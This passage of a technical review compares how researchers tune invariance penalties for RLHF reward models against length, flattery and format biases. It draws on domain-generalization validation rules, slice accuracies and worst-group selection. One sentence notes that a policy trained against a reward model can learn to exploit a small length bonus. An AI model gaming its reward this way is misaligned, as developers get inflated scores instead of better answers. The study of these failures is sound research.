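Li and colleagues are more explicit about their choice. They trained reward models with seven weights between 0.1 and 10 on their mutual-information penalty for length. For each weight, they plotted accuracy on RewardBench next to a measure of bias, such as the correlation between score and length. They chose a weight of 1 as the best balance. Accuracy also peaked there, so choosing by accuracy alone would have given the same weight. They offer no rule for the case where a developer would need one, when a higher weight would lower the correlation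 further but reduce accuracy.

The same paper's results on RM-Bench support a weight of 1 less clearly. This benchmark tests reward models in four subject areas and at three levels of difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a weight of 10 as an overcorrection on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench it gave the best overall score of any method they compared.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
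| Hard | 47.88% | 64.41% |
| Normal | 73.59% | 71.29% |
| Easy | 88.93% | 74.85% |
| Total as reported | 69.35% | 70.18% |

The scores on the three difficulty levels for a weight of 1 average 70.13%, which does not match the total for that weight. By that average, the two weights are practically tied, because the gain on hard items almost exactly offsets the losses on the others.

This resembles the trade-off between conflict pairs and agreement pairs in the two-feature model. Li and colleagues note that simple heuristics often suffice on easy items, and a stronger penalty removes those heuristics. The weight that scores best therefore depends on the mix of items, which the benchmark's designers choose and which may not resemble the responses a policy will produce during training.

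The correlation between reward and length doesn't show which weight is right either. On RM-Bench it was 0.533 for the ordinary reward model and 0.468 for the penalized one. If better answers tend to be longer, even a perfect reward model would show some correlation, so zero may not be the right target. The ordinary model's preference for length is surprising, because the chosen responses in the training data were on average shorter than the rejected ones (623 against 707 tokens, counting the prompt). Held-out pairs from this source might therefore have been less biased towards a weak penalty than usual, but Li and colleagues compared the weights on RewardBench instead.

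They also use a filtered version of RewardBench in their main results, to compare methods for removing format bias. The overlap is only partial. They compared weights on models trained to ignore length, then used the same weight of 1 for sycophancy and format, with different training data. They therefore did not search for a new weight for the tests with an inserted flattering phrase, which makes those results more credible in this respect.

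A weight chosen for Li and colleagues' method might carry over to other datasets, because the method reduces length to whether the chosen response is the longer one. The mutual information between a two-valued attribute and any other variable is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is also the preference loss of a model that scores every response the same. The two parts of the loss are therefore on a similar scale, whatever the lengths in the dataset. The scale of the summed MMD penalty, by contrast, depends on the number of bins. The argument for carrying the weight over is only rough, because Li and colleagues minimize an estimate that can exceed the true mutual information.

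Other papers have used RewardBench for the same purpose. *Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports how its coefficient, $k$, affects the RewardBench score. The 2026 paper on causally motivated inference-time intervention describes an explicit search, using 500 RewardBench items as validation data and running 100 trials over 16,807 possible settings. These settings control an intervention on a trained reward model, so a trial requires no retraining. A training penalty, however, requires training a new reward model for each weight. The method of Li and colleagues takes 67 minutes per model on eight GPUs, so seven weights take about eight hours and 100 would take almost five days.

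Unlike most of these procedures, that search is one another developer could repeat. But its validation items come from the same benchmark the paper uses to compare methods. A developer without labelled pairs from the target distribution could not run an equivalent search, so it is close to oracle tuning.

### What a plateau shows

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, Yang and colleagues varied five coefficients of their reward model one at a time, holding the others at their defaults, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. They call the model CausalRM, a name that a different 2026 paper also uses. Four of the coefficients multiply terms in the loss. The fifth sets the strength of gradient reversal, which reverses the adversarial head's training signal before it reaches the rest of the network.

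| Coefficient | Default | Range described as stable |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Gradient reversal | 1 | 0.25 to 2 |
| Compression of the part that feeds the score | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Compression of the other part | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Reconstruction of the original representation | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

If accuracy hardly changes when a coefficient varies tenfold, a developer who picks a somewhat wrong value loses little accuracy. Such a plateau also limits how much the original researchers could have gained by tuning the coefficient on their test data.

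The first two ranges are largely the same finding, because the adversarial head's signal to the rest of the network is proportional to the product of the two coefficients. When one coefficient varies and the other stays at its default, the stable range of that product is 0.01 to 0.1 in one case and 0.0125 to 0.1 in the other. Raising the adversarial weight to 0.2, only four times its default, lowers accuracy, so the stable range does not extend especially far above the default.

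The upper limit for compression is less certain. Yang and colleagues include 0.01 in the stable range for the part that feeds the score, but also give it as an example of an extreme value at which accuracy falls. They say accuracy falls at extreme values because the penalties overwhelm the preference signal.

Whether the plateau is flat enough depends on the size of the improvement. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, the factored model scored 81.1% and the ordinary reward model 78.7%, so a one-point variation within the plateau would be a substantial part of the 2.4-point advantage. Varying one coefficient at a time also does not test combinations, such as strong compression with a strong adversarial loss.

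The plateau ends before the weights reach zero. Without the adversarial loss, average accuracy on the five out-of-distribution benchmarks fell from 85.6% to 81.5%, below the ordinary reward model's 83.0%. Removing both compression terms lowered it to 74.6%. Adopting the architecture with badly chosen weights could therefore produce a worse reward model than the ordinary one.

A reward model's invariance can change even when its accuracy stays stable. Yang and colleagues grouped responses by length and computed the average reward for each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for the full model and 0.13 without the adversarial loss. Dependence on length must therefore change between an adversarial weight of zero and the default of 0.05, but the sweep covers only accuracy. A developer who wants the smallest weight that removes the dependence on length would have to measure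 that dependence separately.

The main reward-model results for mathematics come from the same seven benchmarks. Accuracy peaks near the defaults, but Yang and colleagues do not explain how they chose those values. Five of the benchmarks differ from the training distribution, so this comparison uses labelled out-of-distribution data, which a developer usually lacks. Such data are easier to obtain in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution can form a preference pair, than in open-ended dialogue, which has no equally simple check.

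The dialogue experiments may be the better evidence for the default values. Yang and colleagues used the same training recipe for dialogue, and the factored model was more accurate than the ordinary one both in distribution (72.3% against 70.6%) and on other datasets (62.3% against 59.7%). If they chose the defaults using mathematics, they got these gains without tuning on dialogue.

### How much tuning the competing methods received

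A new method can look better than an old one because its developers tuned it more carefully. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this in their length experiment by giving the ordinary reward model almost as many runs as the penalized ones. But the ordinary model's runs vary only how the policy learns from a single kind of reward model, so the two searches don't cover the same kinds of choices.

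Yang and colleagues say they followed the official configuration for every competing method. That doesn't determine the weight of the MMD penalty, because Wang and colleagues published grids and chosen values for particular datasets but no general recommendation. With length as the known attribute, the MMD model scored 69.3% in distribution and 83.6% out of distribution, compared with 70.1% and 85.6% for the factored model. The in-distribution gap of 0.8 points is small enough that a different MMD weight might have closed it.

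Their comparison with InfoRM, which compresses a reward model's whole representation without specifying a spurious attribute, raises a similar doubt. They gave InfoRM's compression term the officially recommended weight of 0.1, but the corresponding term in their own model has a weight of 0.001, and they cite 0.01 as too high. The two losses may have different scales, so this doesn't prove that InfoRM's weight was wrong, but it would have been worth trying a few others.

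Li and colleagues compared their method with subtracting 0.001 times the response's length from the reward. This is the largest of the seven deductions that Wang and colleagues tried. The right size depends on the scale of the rewards, and a smaller deduction might have performed better. Li and colleagues left the MMD penalty out of their sycophancy comparison because its code was not public.

### The tuning procedures compared

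The table covers the procedures with enough published detail to compare. "Main results" means the results with which the researchers support their method.

| Method and experiment | Values tried | Data used to compare them | Do the same data supply main results? | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, flattering phrase | 0 to 10 | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Wang and colleagues, length | 0.1 to 100, with 10, 20 or 30 bins | Policy win rates and response lengths | Yes, the main result includes all runs | None, and no single weight chosen |
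| Wang and colleagues, concepts | Only the chosen values: 0.1 to 0.3 conditional, 0.5 to 3 marginal | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Wang and colleagues, discrimination | A range of weights | Discrimination scores and win rates | Yes | None |
| Li and colleagues | 0.1 to 10 | RewardBench accuracy and a bias measure | Partly, for format bias | Best balance, without a formula |
| Yang and colleagues | Five coefficients, one at a time | Accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks | Yes for mathematics, no for dialogue | None |
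| Inference-time intervention (2026) | 100 trials over 16,807 settings | 500 RewardBench items | Same benchmark | Search on validation items |

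## Validation rules from domain generalization, and tuning on the target

Researchers in domain generalization face much the same selection problem and have explicit rules for it. They train a model on labelled data from several sources, called domains, and test it on a source it has not seen. The domains might be photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, or X-rays from different hospitals. Many of their methods add a penalty with an adjustable weight. One penalizes the MMD between the model's internal features in different domains, whereas Wang and colleagues penalize the MMD between scores at different values of a known attribute.

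Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested three rules for choosing settings such as the strength of an invariance penalty. They argue that choosing a setting requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and each rule rests on a different one.

### Three ways to choose a setting

Suppose a developer has labelled data from sources A, B and C and will use the model on source D. The developer sets aside a fifth of the data from each of A, B and C for validation.

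Under training-domain validation, the developer holds out part of the data from A, B and C, trains one model per setting on the rest, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. This assumes that D resembles the mixture of A, B and C. Because the method selects by in-distribution accuracy, it tends to favour a weak penalty.

Leave-one-domain-out validation takes more work. For each setting, the developer trains one model on A and B and tests it on C, trains another on A and C and tests it on B, and trains another on B and C and tests it on A. The developer averages the three accuracies, picks the setting with the highest average, and retrains with that setting on all three sources. For $K$ sources and a penalty weight, the choice is

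$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}_k\big(r_\lambda^{(-k)}\big),$$

where $r_\lambda^{(-k)}$ is the model trained without source $k$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_k$ is its accuracy on that source. The assumption is that A, B, C and D are all draws from one distribution over sources, and that the developer wants good average performance under it. The rule is expensive. Five sources and seven weights require 35 training runs before the final retraining, or about 39 hours at Li and colleagues' training speed.

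The third rule, oracle tuning, chooses the penalty strength using labelled data from D, so it needs no assumption about how D relates to the other sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods, but they include it to show how much a better rule could improve results.

### Colored MNIST under each rule

Their testbed, DomainBed, initially covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets. For each algorithm and each choice of test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and applied all three rules to them. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, because a lucky random search can make a method look better than it is. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

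The dataset closest to the reward-model problem is Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits in two classes, coloured red or blue. The shape of the digit indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every domain, so a classifier that used only shape could reach 75% accuracy in each. Colour is a spurious attribute whose agreement rate with the correct label is 0.9 in one domain, 0.8 in another and 0.1 in the last.

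The table shows ordinary training, the MMD penalty, and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. The numbers are from the first version of the paper and give accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over the three choices of that domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | MMD penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
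| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 42.6% |
| Oracle tuning | 58.5% | 70.2% | 63.4% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) later published a larger study under the same title, with 14 algorithms and 58,000 models. It shows the same pattern. In the order of the table's rows, ordinary training scored 51.5%, 36.7% and 57.8%, and IRM scored 52.0%, 40.3% and 67.7%.

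Both rows come from the same search, yet IRM looks useless in the top row and appears to add almost 12 points in the bottom one. In the first version, almost all of the difference comes from the domain with reversed colours, where oracle tuning raised IRM's accuracy from 10.1% to 65.2% and that of ordinary training from 10.0% to 30.0%. On the other two domains, both methods scored 72% or 73% under either rule.

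When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour predicts the correct label in about 85% of training images and shape in 75%. Colour is also the better guide where the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier on the training domains follows colour alone. It scores 85% in validation but 10% on the reversed domain, while a classifier that follows shape scores 75% on both. A developer who selects by validation accuracy gains 10 points in distribution and loses 65 on the target. In *WOODS*, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this design in three synthetic time-series datasets, and ordinary training again scored about 10% out of distribution on each.

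The search probably included stronger IRM penalties that steered the classifier towards shape, since oracle tuning found a good setting. Training-domain validation did not select them because they lowered in-distribution accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the methods have settings, such as a coefficient of zero, at which they behave like ordinary training. A rule that selects those settings makes these methods look no different from the baseline.

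Ordinary training did well on the other two domains because the training data then included the reversed domain. With agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in training, colour is right half the time overall, so it is uninformative in the pooled data. Including a source with the opposite bias therefore kept the model from relying on colour, as the penalty was meant to do.

### Why leave-one-out did worst

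Neither version of the paper explains why leave-one-domain-out validation did so badly on Colored MNIST, but the agreement rates suggest a reason. The dataset has three domains, and one is the test domain, so the rule trains each model on one of the remaining two and validates it on the other.

When the test domain has an agreement rate of 0.8, a classifier trained on the 0.9 domain follows colour and gets 10% of the reversed domain right. A classifier trained on the reversed domain learns the opposite rule and gets 10% of the 0.9 domain right. Any setting that learns the training data well therefore averages 10%, while one that learns nothing averages 50%. The validation rule selects the setting that learns nothing, which should score about 50% on the test domain after retraining. Ordinary training scored 46.6% there in the first version and 50.1% in the published one, compared with 73%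 under training-domain validation. The same happens when the 0.9 domain is the test domain.

When the reversed domain is the test domain, the two remaining domains share the colour bias. A classifier that follows colour scores 80% or 90% on whichever one the developer leaves out, while one that follows shape scores 75%. The rule therefore selects the colour classifier, which scores 10% on the test domain, as with pooled validation.

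A classifier that used shape would have won all of these comparisons except the last. But a penalty that compares domains can't help training find that classifier when only one domain is left to train on. DomainBed's MMD penalty, for instance, has no second domain to compare, so changing its weight should not affect the leave-one-out scores. The penalty in a reward model works within a single source because it compares long responses with short ones (or responses with and without a phrase). Leave-one-out validation should therefore work better for reward models than the Colored MNIST results suggest.

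Leave-one-out validation was much less harmful on the other datasets. Excluding Colored MNIST, ordinary training in the first version averages 69.5% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with leave-one-out. The small remaining loss may occur because leave-one-out chooses settings for models trained on less data.

### Rules for tuning on the target

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its settings, and they consider an algorithm incomplete without such a method. By that standard, most of the reward-model penalties in the previous section are incomplete. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also recommend that researchers who tune on the target disclose it and state how they limited their access to the target data.

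Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited themselves to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each combination of hyperparameters. They trained every model for a fixed number of steps and tested only the final checkpoint, which rules out early stopping on the target. Without a limit like this, a researcher could train on the target data. The limit can also make oracle tuning look worse than a validation rule that doesn't use the target. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, ordinary training scored 67.1% with oracle tuning and 67.5% with training-domain validation.

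They warn in particular against comparing a method tuned on the target with a baseline that wasn't. On Colored MNIST, such a comparison would put IRM 18.2 points ahead of ordinary training. Tuning both on the target reduces the lead to 11.7 points, so over a third of the apparent benefit would have come from tuning. The same could happen if someone chose a reward model's penalty weight on RewardBench but ran the unpenalized baseline only once, with default settings.

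Over all seven datasets, oracle tuning raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%. Nearly half of this gain came from Colored MNIST, and most of the rest from Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. A better selection rule would have gained very little on the other five datasets. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. (The published version repeats this claim, although its own leave-one-out results put CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains, 1.8 points ahead.)

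Target data can also influence hyperparameter selection before the search begins. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers may have narrowed the range of hyperparameters after looking at test results. A paper could then follow a strict selection rule within that range and still benefit from the target labels. Readers would find this hard to detect, because a reward-model paper can list weights from 0.1 to 10 without explaining how its authors chose that range.

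Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains, so that the same setting must be used for all of them. They measured how much better models performed with oracle tuning on the test domains than with selection on data like the training data. On NICO++, a collection of photographs grouped by background, the gain for one set of three test domains fell from 0.49 points to 0.10 when all three had to use the same setting. For another set, it fell from 1.26 to 0.72.

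They interpret the fall as a reduction in leakage, but some of it may occur because different targets can need different settings. In the two-feature model, the best weight on the attribute depends on the target's agreement rate, so no single weight can be best for both a target at 0.8 and one at 0.5, even if the developer chooses it without leakage. This is no objection to using the proposal for a reward model that will score many kinds of responses, since the developer has to ship a single model anyway.

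Oracle tuning remains useful for judging other rules. A researcher who has target labels for some benchmark can select $\hat\lambda$ without them and then compute

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(r_{\lambda^\star}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{target}}(r_{\hat\lambda}),$$

the accuracy lost by not knowing the target. For IRM on the reversed domain, this loss was 55 points with training-domain validation. A rule that loses little on several benchmarks with known targets has some claim to be used where the target is unknown. The claim is only as good as the resemblance between the benchmarks and the real case. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about an earlier proposal to choose hyperparameters on an external dataset, and it applies equally to Li and colleagues' reuse of their length weight for other biases.

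### When in-distribution accuracy is a good guide

A large body of evidence seems to support ordinary in-distribution validation. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlation held on variants of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on wildlife photographs, and across architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations. If it also held across reward models with different penalty weights, ordinary validation would be enough to choose the weight.

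The two-feature model shows how such a correlation can coexist with a bad choice of penalty. In the next table, $\mu$ is again the clarity of the content and $w$ the weight on the attribute. The first four rows are unpenalized models that differ in $\mu$. The last two are penalized versions of the model with $\mu=1$.

| Reward model | Accuracy at $\rho=0.8$, as in training | Accuracy at $\rho=0.2$ |
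|---|---|---|
| $\mu=0.5$, $w=1.39$ | 81.4% | 34.4% |
| $\mu=1$, $w=0.69$ | 88.8% | 68.7% |
| $\mu=1.5$, $w=0.46$ | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| $\mu=2$, $w=0.35$ | 98.3% | 95.9% |
| $\mu=1$, $w=0.35$ | 87.7% | 77.7% |
| $\mu=1$, $w=0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The two accuracies rise together among the unpenalized models, even though all four use the attribute. A model that judges content more accurately is more accurate everywhere and relies less on the attribute. Among the three models with $\mu=1$, however, the accuracies move in opposite directions. Across models that vary mostly in ability, the overall correlation would be strongly positive, but it would still mislead a developer comparing penalty weights on one base model.

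This suggests that in-distribution accuracy is a reasonable way to choose a base model or a learning rate, since these mostly affect how well the reward model captures content. Choosing the penalty weight requires other evidence. The published DomainBed results are consistent with this split. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised average accuracy on unseen domains by 3.7 points, more than any of the specialized algorithms achieved. The split is imperfect because training length can affect both the model's ability and its reliance on the attribute, as Teney and colleagues' results on early stopping suggest.

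Miller and colleagues also report exceptions, with a weaker correlation under some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and in Camelyon17, a tissue classification dataset. They give a possible explanation using Gaussian data, where the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance. Colored MNIST is an exception by design, because its designers reversed a correlation between color and label that was stronger than the real signal.

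Shifts in naturally collected data are usually less extreme. On the six real datasets in WOODS that report accuracy or a similar score, models trained the ordinary way scored 5 to 33 points lower out of distribution, compared with 58 to 79 points lower on the synthetic datasets. These drops alone do not show that validation accuracy ranks models wrongly, because every model might drop by about the same amount.

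*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing when invariance methods are worth using. It compares eight methods on chest X-rays and intensive-care records. On the real imaging data, the methods did not consistently beat ordinary training by a significant margin. They gave modest gains in some of the intensive-care experiments with an artificially added shift, but only when the spurious correlation was strong. In *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a more recent benchmark that tests 16 methods on recognizing human activities from sensor data, no method was consistently best.

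For a reward model, the risk of selecting by validation accuracy therefore depends heavily on the strength of the spurious correlation. The risk is much lower when length has an agreement rate of 0.58, as in the dialogue data that Zhao and colleagues used, than when a flattering phrase has a rate of 0.8. But these comparisons all measure accuracy on a fixed set of test examples, and a policy trained against the reward model can learn to produce responses that exploit even a small bonus for length.

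### Sources of preference data

To use leave-one-out validation on a reward model, a developer has to decide what counts as a domain. Preference pairs can be grouped by who labelled them, where the prompts came from, which language models wrote the responses, or when the data were collected. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues distinguish domains defined by source from domains defined by time, and preference data often arrive in rounds, with a newer policy writing the responses each time.

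Leaving out a pool of annotators shows whether the reward model has learned the habits of particular raters. Leaving out a prompt source, such as programming questions, mostly shows whether it can judge a new subject. For length, grouping by response generator may be most informative, because language models differ in how much they write and in whether their longer answers are better. None of these groupings helps much unless the agreement rate differs between groups.

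The two-feature model makes this precise. Its accuracy is linear in $\rho$, so for a fixed $w$ the average accuracy over several sources equals the accuracy at their average agreement rate:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Acc}_{\rho_k}(w)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\bar\rho}(w), \qquad \bar\rho=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k.$$

Averaging over sources therefore gives no protection on its own. Leave-one-out validation differs from pooled validation only because each model learned its $w$ from the other sources. The next table shows how much this matters when $\mu=1$, all sources are the same size, and a given penalty shrinks the attribute's weight by the same fraction in every training run. Pooled validation would select a penalty of zero in every case.

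| Agreement rates of the sources | Attribute weight without a penalty | Share of it that leave-one-out keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.69 | All |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.69 | About 90% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.42 | About 60% |
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.31 | None |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | Nothing to remove |

If every source has the same length bias, the held-out source is just more validation data, and leave-one-out selects $\lambda=0$. This could easily happen, because annotators in separate pools may have received similar instructions to prefer informative answers. If a single language model labelled all the pairs, its bias toward long answers would appear in every source, whatever the prompts. Even a moderate spread of agreement rates, from 0.7 to 0.9, barely changes the choice, because using length still helps on every source.

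Including a source in which length doesn't predict preference changes the result considerably. With one biased source and one balanced source, leave-one-out selects full invariance. Adding a second biased source restores more than half of the weight on length, because using length now improves the score in two of the three tests. The developer could get the same effect by splitting one biased dataset in two and treating the halves as separate sources. Anyone who reports a penalty weight chosen this way should therefore also report how they divided the data.

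Before training, a developer can compute the agreement rate in each source from the recorded lengths and labels. If the rates are similar, leave-one-out isn't worth the extra training. These rates sometimes differ between real sources. Chosen responses tended to be longer in Zhao and colleagues' data and shorter in Li and colleagues' data.

Zhang and colleagues tried another approach, reserving one environment for validation only. In one of their set-ups, they added an artificial feature that agreed with the label in, for example, 100%, 90% and 80% of cases in the three training environments, 50% in the validation environment and 10% in the test environment. The validation environment represents limited data from conditions closer to those in which the model will be used. A developer of reward models could reserve a source in the same way, ideally one where length and preference are unrelated.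 This prevents biased sources from outweighing the balanced one and needs only one training run per penalty weight.

Reserving a source amounts to guessing what the target is like. In the two-feature model, selecting on a source with agreement rate $\rho$ gives the attribute weight that is best at that rate, which is zero for a source at 0.5 and about 0.2 for a source at 0.6. If the target's rate is 0.2, neither weight is the most accurate choice, though both are much better than a weight of 0.69. The reserved source also has to resemble the target in other ways. A set of short factual questions might have an agreement rate of 0.5 and still be a poor test of how the reward model scores long essays.

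Any rule based on sources has two further problems. First, a penalty can make a model invariant on the sources it has seen but not on others. Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, identifies this as the reason most algorithms fail on Colored MNIST, and also finds that the main cause of error changes with the strength of regularization. Second, the model may have seen data similar to the held-out source during pretraining. Yu and colleagues found that on Office-Home, training only the last layer of a pretrained network gave 67.9% on unseen domains, compared with 65.5% for training the whole network. They take this as a sign that much of the performance came from pretraining on similar images. A reward model usually starts from a language model trained on a large share of public text, which may include the held-out source's prompts and answers.

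Leave-one-out validation assumes that the target is another draw from the distribution that produced the existing sources. This assumption is probably least plausible for the responses that matter most in RLHF, which are the policy's own. Those responses come from a search for high scores under this particular reward model, so they will tend to contain whatever it scores too highly. If the developer has collected preferences in several rounds, training on the earlier rounds and holding out the latest comes closer to this situation than holding out a random source, because the latest responses at least come from a policy trained using an earlier reward model.

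## Validating on slices and independence statistics from the training distribution

The rules in the previous section compare one source of preference data with another. A developer who has recorded the attribute for every response can do something similar within a single source, because the attribute predicts the wrong response in some of its held-out pairs. Without collecting new labels, the developer can measure accuracy on those pairs separately, or measure directly how strongly the scores depend on the attribute.

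### Agreement pairs and conflict pairs

Let $A$ be accuracy on the held-out agreement pairs and $C$ accuracy on the held-out conflict pairs. In-distribution accuracy weights these two slices by how common they are in the training distribution. The developer can instead weight them by an agreement rate $\rho'$ that the target might have:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\rho'} = \rho' A + (1-\rho')\,C.$$

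Balanced accuracy is accuracy at an agreement rate of $\rho'=0.5$. In the two-feature model, $A=\Phi(\mu+w)$ and $C=\Phi(\mu-w)$, so balanced accuracy is highest at $w=0$, where the model uses content alone. With $\mu=1$ and a training agreement rate of 0.8, the content-only model scores about five points higher than the unpenalized model on balanced accuracy and about five points lower on in-distribution accuracy.

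The formula assumes that the target differs from the training data only in how often the two kinds of pair occur. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, call this subpopulation shift and note that guarding against every possible mixture of groups amounts to guarding against the worst single group. A developer who doesn't know the target's agreement rate could therefore choose the penalty weight that maximizes the lower of the two slice accuracies.

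In the two-feature model, worst-slice accuracy, like balanced accuracy, is highest at $w=0$, but it changes much faster near that point. Reducing $w$ from 0.35 to zero raises worst-slice accuracy by 9.8 points and balanced accuracy by only 1.4. But the worse slice usually consists of conflict pairs, which are scarce, so the worst-slice estimate is noisier.

When the feature is length, the size of the difference matters as well as its direction. If longer winners are typically 200 words longer than their rivals and shorter winners only 20 words shorter, the conflict pairs hardly test whether the model relies on length. The developer can match the two slices on the size of the gap, though this means discarding some data. When the feature is a phrase, some pairs contain it in both responses or in neither. These pairs belong to neither slice, but they are useful for checking how well the model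 judges content.

### What worst-group selection is worth

Most of the evidence on selecting by slices comes from classification, where a group is a combination of class and attribute, such as water birds photographed on land. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested seven training methods on two image and two text datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and chose the settings and the stopping point by accuracy on the worst validation group. They then chose again by average validation accuracy, which doesn't require attribute labels.

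Selecting by average accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method. The table shows results for four of the seven methods, averaged over the datasets.

| Training method | Uses group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, selected by worst group | Worst-group accuracy, selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
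| Sampling all groups equally often | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high loss | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

All three methods that used group labels in training did worse when selected by average accuracy than ordinary training did when selected by worst-group accuracy. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training one, as Idrissi and colleagues also conclude. A developer who records the attribute to compute an invariance penalty, but then chooses $\lambda$ by overall accuracy, may lose much of the benefit of recording it.

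The choice of checkpoint also matters, because worst-group accuracy under equal sampling and group DRO often peaked early in training and then declined in these experiments. It makes sense to compute balanced accuracy for several saved checkpoints at each penalty weight, since early stopping on validation loss could favour a more biased checkpoint.

Classifiers can also be selected by their accuracy on the worst class, but this does not help with preference data. *Change is Hard* compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that this criterion worked well even without any record of the attribute. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below an oracle's when training was stopped by worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when it was stopped by overall accuracy. In a preference pair, the class is only whether the better response comes first or second. If the order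 is random, both classes contain the same mix of agreement and conflict pairs, so worst-class accuracy is only a noisier measure of overall accuracy.

The shortcut probably works because rare classes and rare groups tend to coincide. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, only 15% of people are blond and fewer than 1% are blond men. Of the six datasets, *Change is Hard* lists only MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, as having a spurious correlation without class imbalance. On MetaShift, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5 points and selecting by overall accuracy lost 1.9, so the shortcut hardly helped.

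### When nobody has recorded the attribute

Balanced accuracy protects only against the attributes used to form the slices. Suppose a developer balances the pairs by length, but a second attribute, such as bullet points, has an agreement rate of 0.8 among both long and short winners. A reward model can then gain accuracy on both slices, and therefore on their average, by favoring bullet points. Developers may not think to slice by some attributes at all. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, gives the example of hospital tags and medical devices that appear in chest X-rays but are not recorded.

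Several methods try to infer the groups. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters training images by their visual features, assigns validation images to the same clusters, and selects models by accuracy on these pseudo-groups. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh, 2024) infers environments from the data and tunes by accuracy in the worst one.

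Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed perturbation to the inputs of a fully trained classifier. Predictions flip far more often on examples that contradict the spurious correlation, because the classifier had to memorize them individually. Using these examples to rebalance the training data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels.

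None of these experiments involves preference pairs, where the same signals might identify something else. A reward model may also have to memorize pairs that annotators mislabelled or found almost equal, so the fragile examples could be a mixture of conflict pairs and noise. Reading them by hand may still help the developer discover an attribute to record.

Claims that a method works without group labels also need checking, because the labels are sometimes used to select the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy with true annotations to choose the final checkpoint of every method it compared, including methods that do not use annotations in training. By contrast, the method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy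 on Waterbirds with no group annotations and selection by mean validation accuracy, compared with 90.9% with annotations. But the paper limits this finding to validation data that represent the test distribution, and the developer of a reward model can't count on having such data.

### Few conflict pairs

Conflict pairs are most needed when correlations are strong, but strong correlations also make them scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this situation by limiting most of their image datasets to 800 training and 200 validation examples. In one version, the attribute matched the class 98% of the time. Each of the two minority groups then had two validation images, so a single image could change a group's accuracy by 50 points. They conclude that this scarcity makes model selection and hyperparameter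 tuning unreliable.

Artificial preference data can have the same problem. If Wang and colleagues inserted their flattering phrase independently in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, the phrase would appear only in the rejected response in 4% of pairs, which gives 40 conflict pairs per 1,000.

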